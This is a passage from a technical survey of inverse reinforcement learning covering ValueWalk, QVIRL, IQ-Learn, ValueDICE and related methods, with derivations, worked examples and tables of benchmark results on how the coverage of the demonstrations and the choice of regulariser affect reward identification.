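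*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator comes with a declared upper bound on its loss, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator's bound is smaller than the share of its time spent on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. For example, if 100 pairs have been seen and the added demonstrator spends 10 per cent of its time on new ones, its bound must be below 0.001 to meet this condition.

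They also limit how much return a truly optimal policy could appear to lose under any remaining reward. If some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to the optimal one and their declared bounds are small, this apparent loss is small too. Another theorem shows that demonstrators with sufficiently varied behaviour can be enough even if none is nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues construct examples where a maximum-entropy method has a fixed error however good the demonstrators are, even though the method sets each demonstrator's temperature from that demonstrator's declared bound. Maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

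These guarantees depend on the declared bounds being correct. If someone overstates a demonstrator's skill, the learner may exclude the true reward. The bounds also don't fix the level of each state's value, since any constant reward satisfies all of them.

### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian learner keeps many possible rewards instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and gives more weight to those that make the demonstrations likely. The result is a posterior distribution. The usual likelihood is a product over all entries (s, a) in the log:

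product of exp(beta Q_opt(s,a)) / sum over b of exp(beta Q_opt(s,b)).

The rationality coefficient beta is 1 divided by the temperature. Earlier methods proposed a reward, solved the whole planning problem to find Q_opt, calculated the likelihood and repeated this thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation, because it is much easier to get from a Q-function to a reward. For a finite problem with known transitions, their method, ValueWalk, works as follows:

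1. Propose a Q-value for every state and action.
2. Calculate the reward r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - gamma E[max over a' of Q(s',a')], with a smooth approximation to the maximum.
3. Multiply the likelihood by the prior density of this reward and by a determinant that corrects for working with Q-values instead of rewards.
4. Use the result to accept or reject the proposal, then repeat.

The calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use gradients to propose Q-functions that are far from the current one but still plausible. The table gives the seconds needed in square gridworlds to produce one effective sample, which is as informative as one independent draw. PolicyWalk is the original method that proposes rewards.

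| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the likelihood, so only the prior constrains their overall level. In the smallest gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues used an independent normal prior for each reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The expert headed for a final square whose true reward was 10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative rewards there, because the expert might have been going there to escape worse rewards elsewhere. A method that returns only one reward estimate would not show this possibility.

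ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by using a parametric Q-function instead of a table. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, it needed fewer demonstrations to approach expert performance than AVRIL, a Bayesian method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-function. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with an approximation that scales to larger problems. The method, QVIRL, represents uncertainty about Q_opt as a joint normal distribution. A neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of each Q-value, and features that determine how strongly different Q-values are correlated. The correlations matter because the demonstrations can establish the difference between two Q-values while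 leaving their common level uncertain.

The reward formula contains the maximum of several normal variables, which isn't itself normally distributed. QVIRL approximates this maximum with a normal distribution that has nearly the same mean and variance, so the reward distribution is also normal. Training increases the likelihood of the expert's actions and penalises reward distributions that are far from the prior. The prior is a normal distribution in gridworlds. Larger tasks use a Gaussian process, which extends the normal distribution to functions.

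Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. They rescaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 100.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Return of the learned policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | -22.2 |

In Lunar Lander and Highway, a driving simulator, QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. On average, the others caught up with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen images, using 20 demonstrations. On Pong, it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, which learns a single soft Q-function, and 19.1 for behavioural cloning. On Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740 and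 behavioural cloning 597. QVIRL scored below IQ-Learn on both games but has the advantage of estimating uncertainty.

In all these QVIRL tests, Bajgar and colleagues calculated or trained a Q-function, sampled the expert's actions from it with the softmax rule, and gave QVIRL the true rationality coefficient. The coverage of 90 per cent therefore shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well when the behavioural model is correct, but not how often the intervals would contain the true reward of a person who makes mistakes at a fixed rate or holds false beliefs.

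In a separate gridworld test, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong rationality coefficient. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality did less harm than overestimating it, and with few demonstrations an underestimate gave the best results. But these experts still followed the softmax rule. For the driver with the faulty map, even the correct temperature would not help. The motorway's true advantage is 2, but after 400 choices split evenly between the roads, a Bayesian learner with a weak prior would put it between about -0.2 and 0.2 with 95 per cent probability. More trips with the same split would narrow the interval around zero.

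## What the demonstrations must cover

Even if an expert follows the softmax rule exactly, a learner can recover values only where it has data. Different calculations need different kinds of coverage:

- **Action coverage.** To find the differences in Q* within a state, a learner must see every action there often enough to estimate its probability.
- **Next-state coverage.** Bellman equations use the value of the next state, so the log must also show what the expert does there.
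- **Coverage for reuse.** If someone plans a new policy with the recovered values, the log must contain the states and actions that the new policy will reach.

A log of complete trajectories usually has next-state coverage, because every next state except the last is also a state in which the expert acts. A log from a single hospital ward may lack it, because the log shows some patients leaving for intensive care but not how doctors treat them there. The anchor equation for a ward state then contains the value of an intensive-care state, which no other equation determines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* excludes such logs by assuming that every next state lies within the range of sampled states.

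Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from a fixed dataset with rewards, measure coverage for reuse with a concentrability coefficient. This is usually the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. For example, if a new route puts a driver in a tunnel 20 per cent of the time and the tunnel makes up 0.1 per cent of the log, the ratio is 200. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, distinguishes data that cover every policy from data that meet the weaker condition of covering a single policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that improvement is impossible without further assumptions if the coefficient is infinite for the optimal policy.

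Enough demonstrations will always cover the expert's own policy. But if a bridge closes and the best detour runs through streets the expert driver never used, any Q-values for those streets are extrapolations.

### Why good experts leave gaps

Action coverage is harder to get from a better expert, who makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two actions differ in value by 4. An expert with a temperature of 1 takes the worse action about once in 56 visits to the state. A more careful expert, with a temperature of 0.5, takes it about once in 2,980 visits.

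For a rare action, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the action occurs, however long the demonstration log is. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 100 occurrences, or nearly 300,000 visits to this one state by the careful expert.

If an action never occurs, researchers commonly add a small imaginary count for every action to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose an expert visits a state 100 times and always takes the same one of two actions. Adding one imaginary observation of each action gives a value difference of log 101, or 4.6, while adding a hundredth of an observation of each gives 9.2. Both figures are consistent with the data, which show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the other action has a probability below about 3 per cent, so the difference is at least 3.5. A neural network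 also gives a finite answer, but for an action absent from its training data, that answer depends on the network's design and training.

Good experts also avoid bad states, so the demonstrations may contain too little data for the anchor equation. If the anchor is "no treatment", the value of a sick patient's state depends on the value after one untreated day, which depends on the value after two, and so on. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated on 10 per cent of days, and each day's decision is independent, only one in 100,000 five-day periods will be entirely untreated. Yet at a discount factor of 0.95, the value after those five days still has a weight of 0.77 in the calculation.

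### How an error in the anchor's probability grows

In the anchor equation, a state's value includes -log pi(a0|s) and gamma times the expected value of the next state. Suppose a learner underestimates the anchor's probability by half in every state. This could happen if someone cleaned the log by deleting half of the entries for a rarely used anchor, thinking they were slips. The estimate of log pi(a0|s) is then too low by log 2, or 0.693, which raises the value of the current state by 0.693. The next state's value is too high for the same reason, as is the value of the state after that. With gamma at 0.95, the total error is

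0.693 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + ...) = 0.693 / 0.05 = 13.9.

In Geng and colleagues' method, the regression targets contain the estimated log-probability, so even a perfect fit to the equation reproduces any error in that estimate.

An error of 13.9 in every state makes the recovered rewards for other actions too high by only about 0.7, because most of the error cancels when the learner subtracts 0.95 times the next state's value. The recovered rewards are much less accurate if the error varies between states.

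For example, a taxi driver works in the north and south of a city, and the anchor action is waiting, which never takes the taxi from one district to the other. If the learner estimates the probability of waiting correctly in the north but halves it in the south, the recovered values are correct in the north and 13.9 too high in the south. The recovered reward is then 13.2 too low for driving south and about 13.9 too high for driving back. The driver appears to strongly dislike going south and strongly like returning, but only because one estimated probability is off by a factor of two.

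A large log of demonstrations with a consistent bias can give worse value estimates than a smaller log without it, because independent errors in different states partly cancel as they accumulate, but systematic errors don't.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

One response to poor coverage is to add data from people or policies other than the expert, as some versions of inverse soft Q-learning do. Such data can show where actions lead, even if they don't show what the expert prefers. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, use a set of transitions from any source alongside the expert's trajectories. Their method works as follows:

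1. Fit a model P_hat of the transition probabilities. For robots, this is a group of neural networks that each predict the next state and the uncertainty of the prediction.
2. Define a penalty U(s,a), which is more negative where the predictions are more uncertain.
3. For a candidate reward r, find the soft-optimal policy in the fitted model when each step earns r + U.
4. Adjust r to make the expert's actions more likely under that policy.

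In practice, the method alternates between small improvements to the policy and to the reward, so it doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward.

The quantity to maximise is L, the expected discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Zeng and colleagues replace it with a more convenient objective, L_hat, which is the expert's return, including penalties, minus the highest soft value available in the fitted model. They prove that

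|L - L_hat| <= [gamma C_v / (1 - gamma)] × E_expert[ ||P(.|s,a) - P_hat(.|s,a)||_1 ].

The constant C_v limits the size of the state values. The expression inside the expectation, the coverage term, adds up the errors in the predicted probabilities of all next states, and E_expert averages this total over the state-action pairs the expert visits. If a pair accounts for one expert step in a thousand, a poor prediction for it therefore has a weight of only 0.001.

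A second theorem gives the number of transitions needed for a reward whose likelihood is within epsilon of the best. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

(number of expert-visited pairs) × (number of expert-visited states) / [(1 - gamma)^2 epsilon^2],

with a minimum number of samples for every expert-visited pair. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the data needn't cover the whole state-action space. This helps less than it seems to if the expert is soft-optimal, because such an expert takes every action with some probability. The expert-visited pairs then include every pair that any policy could reach. The real saving comes from the weights in the first bound, which make errors at rare pairs less important.

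Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations and three sources of transitions: a partly trained policy, the training history of such a policy, and a mixture of partly trained and expert behaviour. The mixture covers the expert's states best. The table gives average returns, including those for behavioural cloning, which was trained on the expert demonstrations alone.

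| Robot | Partly trained | Training history | Mixture | Cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

Returns rose with better coverage on all three robots. On Hopper, cloning did better than the method when the transitions came from the partly trained policy.

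The penalty U doesn't identify the value of a poorly covered action. The policy in the fitted model depends only on the sum of the reward and the penalty, r + U, so a flexible enough reward can offset any change in U and leave the fit unchanged. With a more restricted reward, the penalty steers the policy away from places where the model may be wrong. The guarantee also concerns the likelihood of the expert's actions, so it can't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping, which give the same likelihood in a given model.

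### Certainly and possibly compatible rewards

Lazzati and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic, optimal expert, no algorithm can learn the feasible reward set from data with partial coverage, even with infinitely many samples. Whether a reward makes the expert optimal depends on where the actions the expert didn't take would have led, and the data may not include those transitions.

Lazzati and colleagues consider every transition model that agrees with the data. A reward is certainly compatible if it makes the expert optimal under all of these models, and possibly compatible if it does so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between these two sets of rewards, and they prove that no learnable sets bound it more tightly.

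For example, a driver always takes a five-minute road to a motorway and never a two-minute side street. The true rewards are -5 for the road and -2 for the side street, and the driver accepts the slower start because the motorway saves time later. If no one has recorded where the side street leads, it might lead to the same motorway, and the driver's choice would then be a mistake under the true rewards. The true rewards are therefore possibly, but not certainly, compatible with the log.

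The same reasoning leads to what Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". If the only data come from a deterministic expert, every certainly compatible reward gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an unseen action might always lead to the same next states as the expert's action, and then only the immediate rewards could explain the choice. A learner that accepts only certainly compatible rewards therefore has to exclude any explanation in which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later benefit. Data showing that the side street leads somewhere else can make such explanations certainly compatible again.

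Lazzati and colleagues provide two algorithms that use expert trajectories and a second dataset from a more exploratory policy. IRLO inserts estimated transition probabilities into the definitions of the two sets. PIRLO also allows for error in those estimates. It keeps a reward in the certain set only if the reward meets that set's definition under all plausible transition probabilities, and removes a reward from the possible set only if the reward meets that set's definition under none of them. With high probability, the true set then lies between PIRLO's two estimates even when data are limited.

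The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on the desired accuracy epsilon, since one observation in each state reveals a deterministic expert's action. The number of exploratory trajectories grows as 1/epsilon^2. PIRLO's stronger guarantee adds a term that grows with the sixth power of the trajectory length.

Neither algorithm fills in missing values, but a user can test a proposed reward with PIRLO to learn whether the data support it, rule it out or are inconclusive. The test calculates in polynomial time the upper and lower limits on the proposed reward's Q-values across the plausible transition probabilities.

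### Lowering the Q-values of unseen actions

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) alternates between updating a Q-function and a reward, without fitting a transition model or a policy. It updates the Q-function by reducing the soft Bellman error under the current reward, with an added penalty from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method. It then fits the reward by regression to Q(s,a) - gamma LSE Q(s',.), the reward that the Bellman equation implies.

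For an action a in the dataset, the penalty is

alpha × [LSE Q(s,.) - Q(s,a)],

where alpha sets its strength. By the softmax rule, the expression in brackets equals minus the log-probability of a. The penalty is therefore alpha times the loss that behavioural cloning minimises, applied to a policy derived from Q. It raises the Q-values of common actions relative to those of rare ones. If the dataset also contains choices by weaker drivers, it favours their actions too.

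For an action that never occurs, this penalty always favours a lower Q-value. In a table with a separate entry for each action, the value would keep falling as long as training continued. With a neural network, the value stops falling at some point, but that point doesn't measure how bad the action is. The low value is a precaution that discourages a later policy from taking an untested action.

The penalty also does not determine the level of value in each state, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the penalty unchanged. Park proves that the method converges to a unique solution, but assumes that the alternating updates form a contraction. The proof that the expert is optimal under the learned reward also assumes that the demonstrations are informative enough to determine the reward's parameters. If the reward class contains two rewards that differ only by shaping,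 nothing in the alternating updates favours one over the other when the data are exact. In robot simulations, BiCQL-ML outperformed behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods, which is evidence that the penalty works in the original environment.

### Linear rewards need less coverage

A learner that can restrict the form of the reward doesn't need to see every action in every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers tasks with a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the learner has access to the MDP, so the learner can find the soft-optimal policy for any candidate weights.

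Their method is min-max inverse reinforcement learning. For each set of weights, it calculates the highest entropy-regularised return any policy could achieve and subtracts the average return of the demonstrations. It then chooses the weights that minimise this difference.

Once the number of expert trajectories, n, is large enough, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the distribution of the expert's trajectories differs from that of the learned policy's. It also falls as 1/n if some weights reproduce the expert's behaviour. Earlier guarantees for this kind of method had a slower rate of 1/sqrt(n) or required the data to cover all states uniformly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when transitions are deterministic and the linear model is correct, no method can improve on their rate for the weights by more than logarithmic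 factors.

The demonstrations don't need to cover every state evenly, because the weights are the same everywhere. A driver's choice at one junction is evidence of how much the driver dislikes delays at every junction. Given the features and where each action leads, the learner can calculate the Q-value of a road the driver never took. This relies on the linear form being correct. If it isn't, the guarantees still hold for the best-fitting weights, but those weights may not describe the expert's preferences.

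The advantage over cloning also depends on whether the reward is simpler than the policy. If the logarithm of the policy is itself linear in d features, up to a constant in each state, cloning achieves a similar rate.

**How the error is measured.** The theorem doesn't give every weight equal importance. For an error x in the weights, it measures the squared size as x^T H x, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the highest achievable return with respect to the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

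x^T H x = (1/tau) × the expected sum, over a trajectory, of A_x(s,a)^2.

Here A_x is the ordinary advantage, without an entropy bonus, for the reward whose weights are the error x. An error matters only as much as it changes how actions compare in states that the soft-optimal policy visits.

For example, a driver's reward might depend on travel time and on the length of rough road. Travel time varies a lot between routes, but the length of rough road is the same on nearly all of them. Suppose H is diagonal, with entries 4 for travel time and 0.0004 for rough road. A squared error of 0.04 in this norm then allows an error of 0.1 in the weight on travel time or 10 in the weight on rough road. The predicted behaviour is good in both cases, because the weight on rough road hardly affects it.

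If every route has the same length of rough road, the second entry is zero. Any error in that weight then has zero size in this norm, and no number of trips can correct it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference has zero size in this norm. Such differences correspond to potential shaping or to rewards in places no policy can reach.

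The main theorem assumes that no such difference exists, and it requires more trajectories as the smallest eigenvalue of H approaches zero. Without this assumption, we can still treat indistinguishable weights as equivalent, but we can't choose between them. Choosing features that exclude shaping therefore serves as a normalisation.

**Likelihood and min-max objectives.** A learner could instead choose the weights that make the expert's actions most likely. For a single trajectory, the two objectives are related by

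-tau × log-likelihood = min-max loss + the sum of [V(s') - E V(s')].

The term in brackets measures luck, meaning how much better the next state turned out than the learner would have expected from the action. The sum also includes luck in the starting state. Luck averages to zero over all possible trajectories, so with unlimited data the two objectives yield the same reward. With a finite sample, they still do if the starting state and transitions are deterministic, because then there is no luck.

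The min-max and maximum-likelihood methods can give different results when transitions are random. If several drivers happen to meet little traffic on a risky road, their short journey times affect the min-max loss but not the likelihood, which depends only on their choices. The min-max method may therefore need more data. However, its loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The negative log-likelihood is generally not convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example in which it is 1.29 for one reward, 1.48 for another and 1.64, higher than both, for the reward halfway between them. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast when transitions are random.

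### Collecting the missing information

A new environment can provide information about a weight that has no effect on behaviour in the original one. If roadworks make some routes rougher than others, the driver's choices start to depend on the weight for rough road.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, unless the reward class is restricted further, a reward learned from one expert can't transfer exactly to every environment close to the original, however small the changes. With two experts, the transfer guarantee improves as their transition probabilities become more different. The paper measures this difference as an angle.

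*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the matrix H to choose where to observe the expert next. The learner first observes the expert in each of a fixed set of environments in turn. Once the estimated weights are reliable enough, it calculates H for each environment and compares H with the information already collected. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where behaviour depends most on weights that are still uncertain.

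After n rounds, the largest loss across the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, and the rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. For an environment outside the set, the bound also includes a bias that more demonstrations can't remove, because behaviour there may depend on weights that had no effect in any of the available environments.

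## Learning one Q-function that implies both reward and policy

Min-max inverse reinforcement learning needs the soft-optimal policy for every candidate reward, so the learner has to solve a planning problem again and again. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this by searching over Q-functions instead of rewards. Any Q-function implies a policy, the softmax of Q, and a reward:

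r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - gamma E[V_Q(s')], where V_Q(s) = LSE Q(s,.).

This is the soft Bellman equation rearranged, so Q is the soft-optimal Q-function for r_Q, and the learner doesn't need a separate planning step. Searching over Q-functions also covers every reward, because the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution Q for each reward.

### Classification scores as values

The idea of calculating a reward from a Q-function is older than IQ-Learn. Klein, Piot and colleagues used it in *A Cascaded Supervised Learning Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their method, Cascaded Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning, is for an expert who always takes the best action. It starts with a classifier that gives every action in a state a score q(s,a) and predicts the action with the highest score. An optimal expert chooses the action with the highest Q-value in the same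 way, so the method treats the scores as Q-values. For each log entry, it calculates

q(s,a) - gamma q(s',a'),

where a' is the expert's next action. A regression then extends these rewards to other states and actions.

Adding the same number to every score in a state doesn't change the classifier's prediction, so the level of the scores depends on how the classifier was built. Piot, Geist and Pietquin later studied the link between imitation and inverse reinforcement learning more formally. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this work used an inverse Bellman operator similar to their own, a formula that turns Q-functions into rewards. *RIZE* (2025), which builds on IQ-Learn, traces the implicit representation of rewards to a 2014 paper by Piot and colleagues.

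### From two searches to one

IQ-Learn starts from a standard problem in imitation learning. Write d_E and d_pi for the occupancy measures of the expert and of a policy pi, multiplied by 1 - gamma so that each adds up to 1, and E_E and E_pi for averages over them. The problem is to find the reward r that maximises, and the policy pi that minimises,

E_E[r(s,a)] - E_pi[r(s,a) - log pi(a|s)] - psi(r).

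The first term is the expert's average reward, and the second is the policy's average reward plus its entropy bonus. The last term, psi, is a regulariser that penalises some rewards more than others. Apart from psi, this is the min-max problem of the previous section with its sign reversed.

For a fixed reward, the best response is the soft-optimal policy. If the reward is r_Q, that policy is the softmax of Q, and its expected return from a starting state s_0, including entropy bonuses, is V_Q(s_0). Substituting both leaves a single maximisation over Q:

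J(Q) = E_E[r_Q(s,a)] - (1 - gamma) E[V_Q(s_0)] - psi(r_Q).

For psi, Garg and colleagues mainly use lambda E_E[r_Q^2], a multiple of the average squared reward over the expert's state-action pairs. They prove that J has a single maximum. As long as all the implied rewards stay below 1/(2 lambda), J is also concave, so any local maximum is the global one. J is concave in the entries of a table of Q-values, but generally not in the weights of a neural network.

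With continuous actions, IQ-Learn avoids computing the log-sum-exp of Q over actions by training a policy pi to approximate the softmax of Q. It replaces V_Q(s) with the average of Q(s,a) - log pi(a|s) over actions drawn from pi, which gives the inverse soft Bellman operator for that policy. For a fixed policy, this operator also pairs each Q-function with exactly one reward.

### The Bellman-flow identity

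The second term of J depends only on starting states, of which a log may contain few. In early experiments, the Q-function overfitted to them. Garg and colleagues therefore rewrite the term with the Bellman-flow identity. For any function V of the state and any policy mu,

E_mu[V(s) - gamma V(s')] = (1 - gamma) E[V(s_0)].

The proof uses the same cancellation that made log pi rank policies correctly. When the terms are summed along a trajectory, everything cancels except V(s_0). Because mu can be any policy, the learner can estimate the term from whatever trajectories it has.

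**Online.** The learner can act in the environment, and it keeps its past transitions in a replay buffer. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one batch of transitions from the expert's log and another from the replay buffer.
2. Average Q(s,a) - gamma V(s') over the expert's batch, and subtract the average of V(s) - gamma V(s') over both batches.
3. Subtract the penalty on squared rewards, and change Q to raise the total.
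4. If actions are continuous, move the policy towards the softmax of Q.

**Offline.** The learner has only the expert's log, so it uses the log for both averages. The terms in V(s') then cancel in every entry, and the learner minimises

-E_E[Q(s,a) - V_Q(s)] + lambda E_E[(Q(s,a) - gamma E[V_Q(s')])^2].

By the softmax rule, Q(s,a) - V_Q(s) is the log-probability of the expert's action. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied reward. Garg and colleagues themselves note that it resembles regularised cloning and conservative Q-learning with all rewards set to zero.

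### The 2021 experiments

In the offline tests, Garg and colleagues used 1 to 15 expert trajectories on three small control tasks, keeping only every fifth or twentieth step. With one trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, where the learner swings up a two-part pendulum, and came close on CartPole, where it balances a pole. IQ-Learn did better than cloning and three other offline methods.

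The table gives average returns from the online tests, which used simulated robots and a single demonstration. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy against a classifier that is trained to distinguish the policy from the expert.

| Robot | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
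| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On six Atari games with 20 demonstrations each, IQ-Learn's scores ranged from 70 per cent of the expert's on BeamRider to 113 per cent on Qbert. IQ-Learn's results were strong for 2021, especially on Humanoid, where the other methods barely learned to walk.

Garg and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on Lunar Lander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. They concluded that IQ-Learn can be used for inverse reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

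The Hopper correlation compares total rewards over whole episodes. CartPole gives the same reward at every step, so its correlation presumably compares totals too. Comparing totals is a weak test of whether the learned values have the right level in each state. Potential shaping changes an episode's discounted total only through its first and last states, so two reward functions that disagree at every step can still produce nearly the same totals. On Hopper, GAIL's classifier also reached a correlation of 0.90, although GAIL isn't designed to recover the expert's reward.

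### What the regulariser decides

Kang examines what is left of IQ-Learn's objective without the regulariser. By the Bellman-flow identity, the first two terms of J are equal to

E_E[Q(s,a) - V_Q(s)] = E_E[log pi_Q(a|s)],

where pi_Q is the softmax of Q. This is the expected log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which is also what behavioural cloning maximises. It holds online as well as offline, provided that the averages are exact.

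Adding any number c(s) to every Q-value in state s leaves the softmax, and so this likelihood, unchanged. The first two terms of J therefore don't determine the overall level of the Q-values in any state; only the regulariser does. Kang calls the choice of regulariser "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification". Garg and colleagues' proof of a single maximum is consistent with this, because the maximum is unique only for a given penalty.

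We can work out which reward the squared penalty selects. For a fixed policy, the best reward for each state-action pair maximises

d_E r - d_pi r - lambda d_E r^2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(s,a) = [1 - d_pi(s,a)/d_E(s,a)] / (2 lambda).

The learned reward is positive where the learned policy goes less often than the expert and negative where it goes more often. If the policy matched the expert exactly, the reward would be zero everywhere. They don't quite match because the entropy bonus pushes the policy towards random behaviour and the reward has to counteract this. The learned reward always averages zero over the expert's behaviour, so it can't show whether the expert's activity is worthwhile.

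The penalty also distorts the differences in Q-value between actions. Suppose a task has one state, gamma is zero, and the expert takes the first of two actions 80 per cent of the time. The true difference in Q* is 1.39. With lambda at 0.5, IQ-Learn's best solution takes the first action 68 per cent of the time and gives a difference of 0.75. With lambda at 0.05, the figures are 78 per cent and 1.26.

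As lambda shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the expert's, and the reward approaches the one with the smallest average square among all those that explain the expert. For the machine owner, this is the rule that made a worn machine worth 0.15 more than a good one, whatever the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a log that starts with good and worn machines in their long-run proportions, it selects these rewards:

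| State and action | Owner's probability | Reward selected by the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Good, replace | 0.2 | -1.02 |
| Worn, keep | 0.4 | -0.31 |
| Worn, replace | 0.6 | 0.23 |

A different penalty selects a different reward. For example, Garg and colleagues also consider replacing the penalty on the squared reward with a hard limit on the reward's size. The best reward then takes only two values, one for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the policy does and the other for pairs that the expert visits less often.

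When transitions are random, a log entry records only one of the possible next states. Kang shows that squaring an error calculated from a single next state adds gamma^2 times the variance of V(s') to the average squared error. A learner that estimates the penalty this way therefore also penalises Q-functions that give the possible next states very different values, even if those states do differ in value.

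### ValueDICE and its reassessment

Researchers had already been through a similar debate about an earlier method, ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, introduced. ValueDICE looks for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Estimating that divergence would normally require fresh data from each new policy. ValueDICE expresses it through an unknown function of states and actions, and writes that function as

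nu(s,a) - gamma E[nu(s',a')],

where a' is the policy's next action. The Bellman-flow identity then removes the average over the policy's own states, so the learner can train on the expert's log alone. Like IQ-Learn, ValueDICE learns a function similar to a Q-function and needs no explicit reward. Unlike IQ-Learn, it trains this function and the policy against each other.

With a single expert trajectory and no access to the environment, ValueDICE did better than behavioural cloning. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found this puzzling, because theory already showed that no offline method can improve much on cloning in the worst case. They point out that the offline objective contains only states the expert visited, so it cannot guide the policy in other states.

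For a finite problem with the discount factor gamma set to zero, the policy learned by behavioral cloning is provably one of ValueDICE's optimal solutions. An attempt to prove this for other discount factors failed. A related method matches occupancy measures by their total absolute difference. For that method, the cloned policy is provably the only optimal solution, given one trajectory and a fixed number of steps.

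Their experiments suggest that the improvement came from a regulariser that ValueDICE's code applied to its neural networks. When Li and colleagues added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, to cloning, it nearly matched the expert too. ValueDICE could also outperform unregularised cloning with gamma set to zero, which makes it ignore the future. When they removed steps from the expert's trajectory, ValueDICE stopped working. The benchmark tasks also favour cloning, since their transitions are deterministic and their starting states vary little.

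*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) shows that ValueDICE's gradient estimates from small batches are always biased, and that mixing in replay data changes the problem ValueDICE solves. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) adds that random transitions are a second source of bias.

Li and colleagues' results give two reasons for caution about IQ-Learn's offline results. Offline IQ-Learn is cloning plus a penalty, so part of its advantage over plain cloning could come from regularisation in general. Comparing it with cloning that uses well-tuned weight decay would help show whether this particular penalty matters. Garg and colleagues also removed steps from the trajectories in their offline tests, the condition under which Li and colleagues found that ValueDICE fails. ValueDICE's poor scores there are therefore weak evidence for IQ-Learn's approach.

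### How the dynamics can still help

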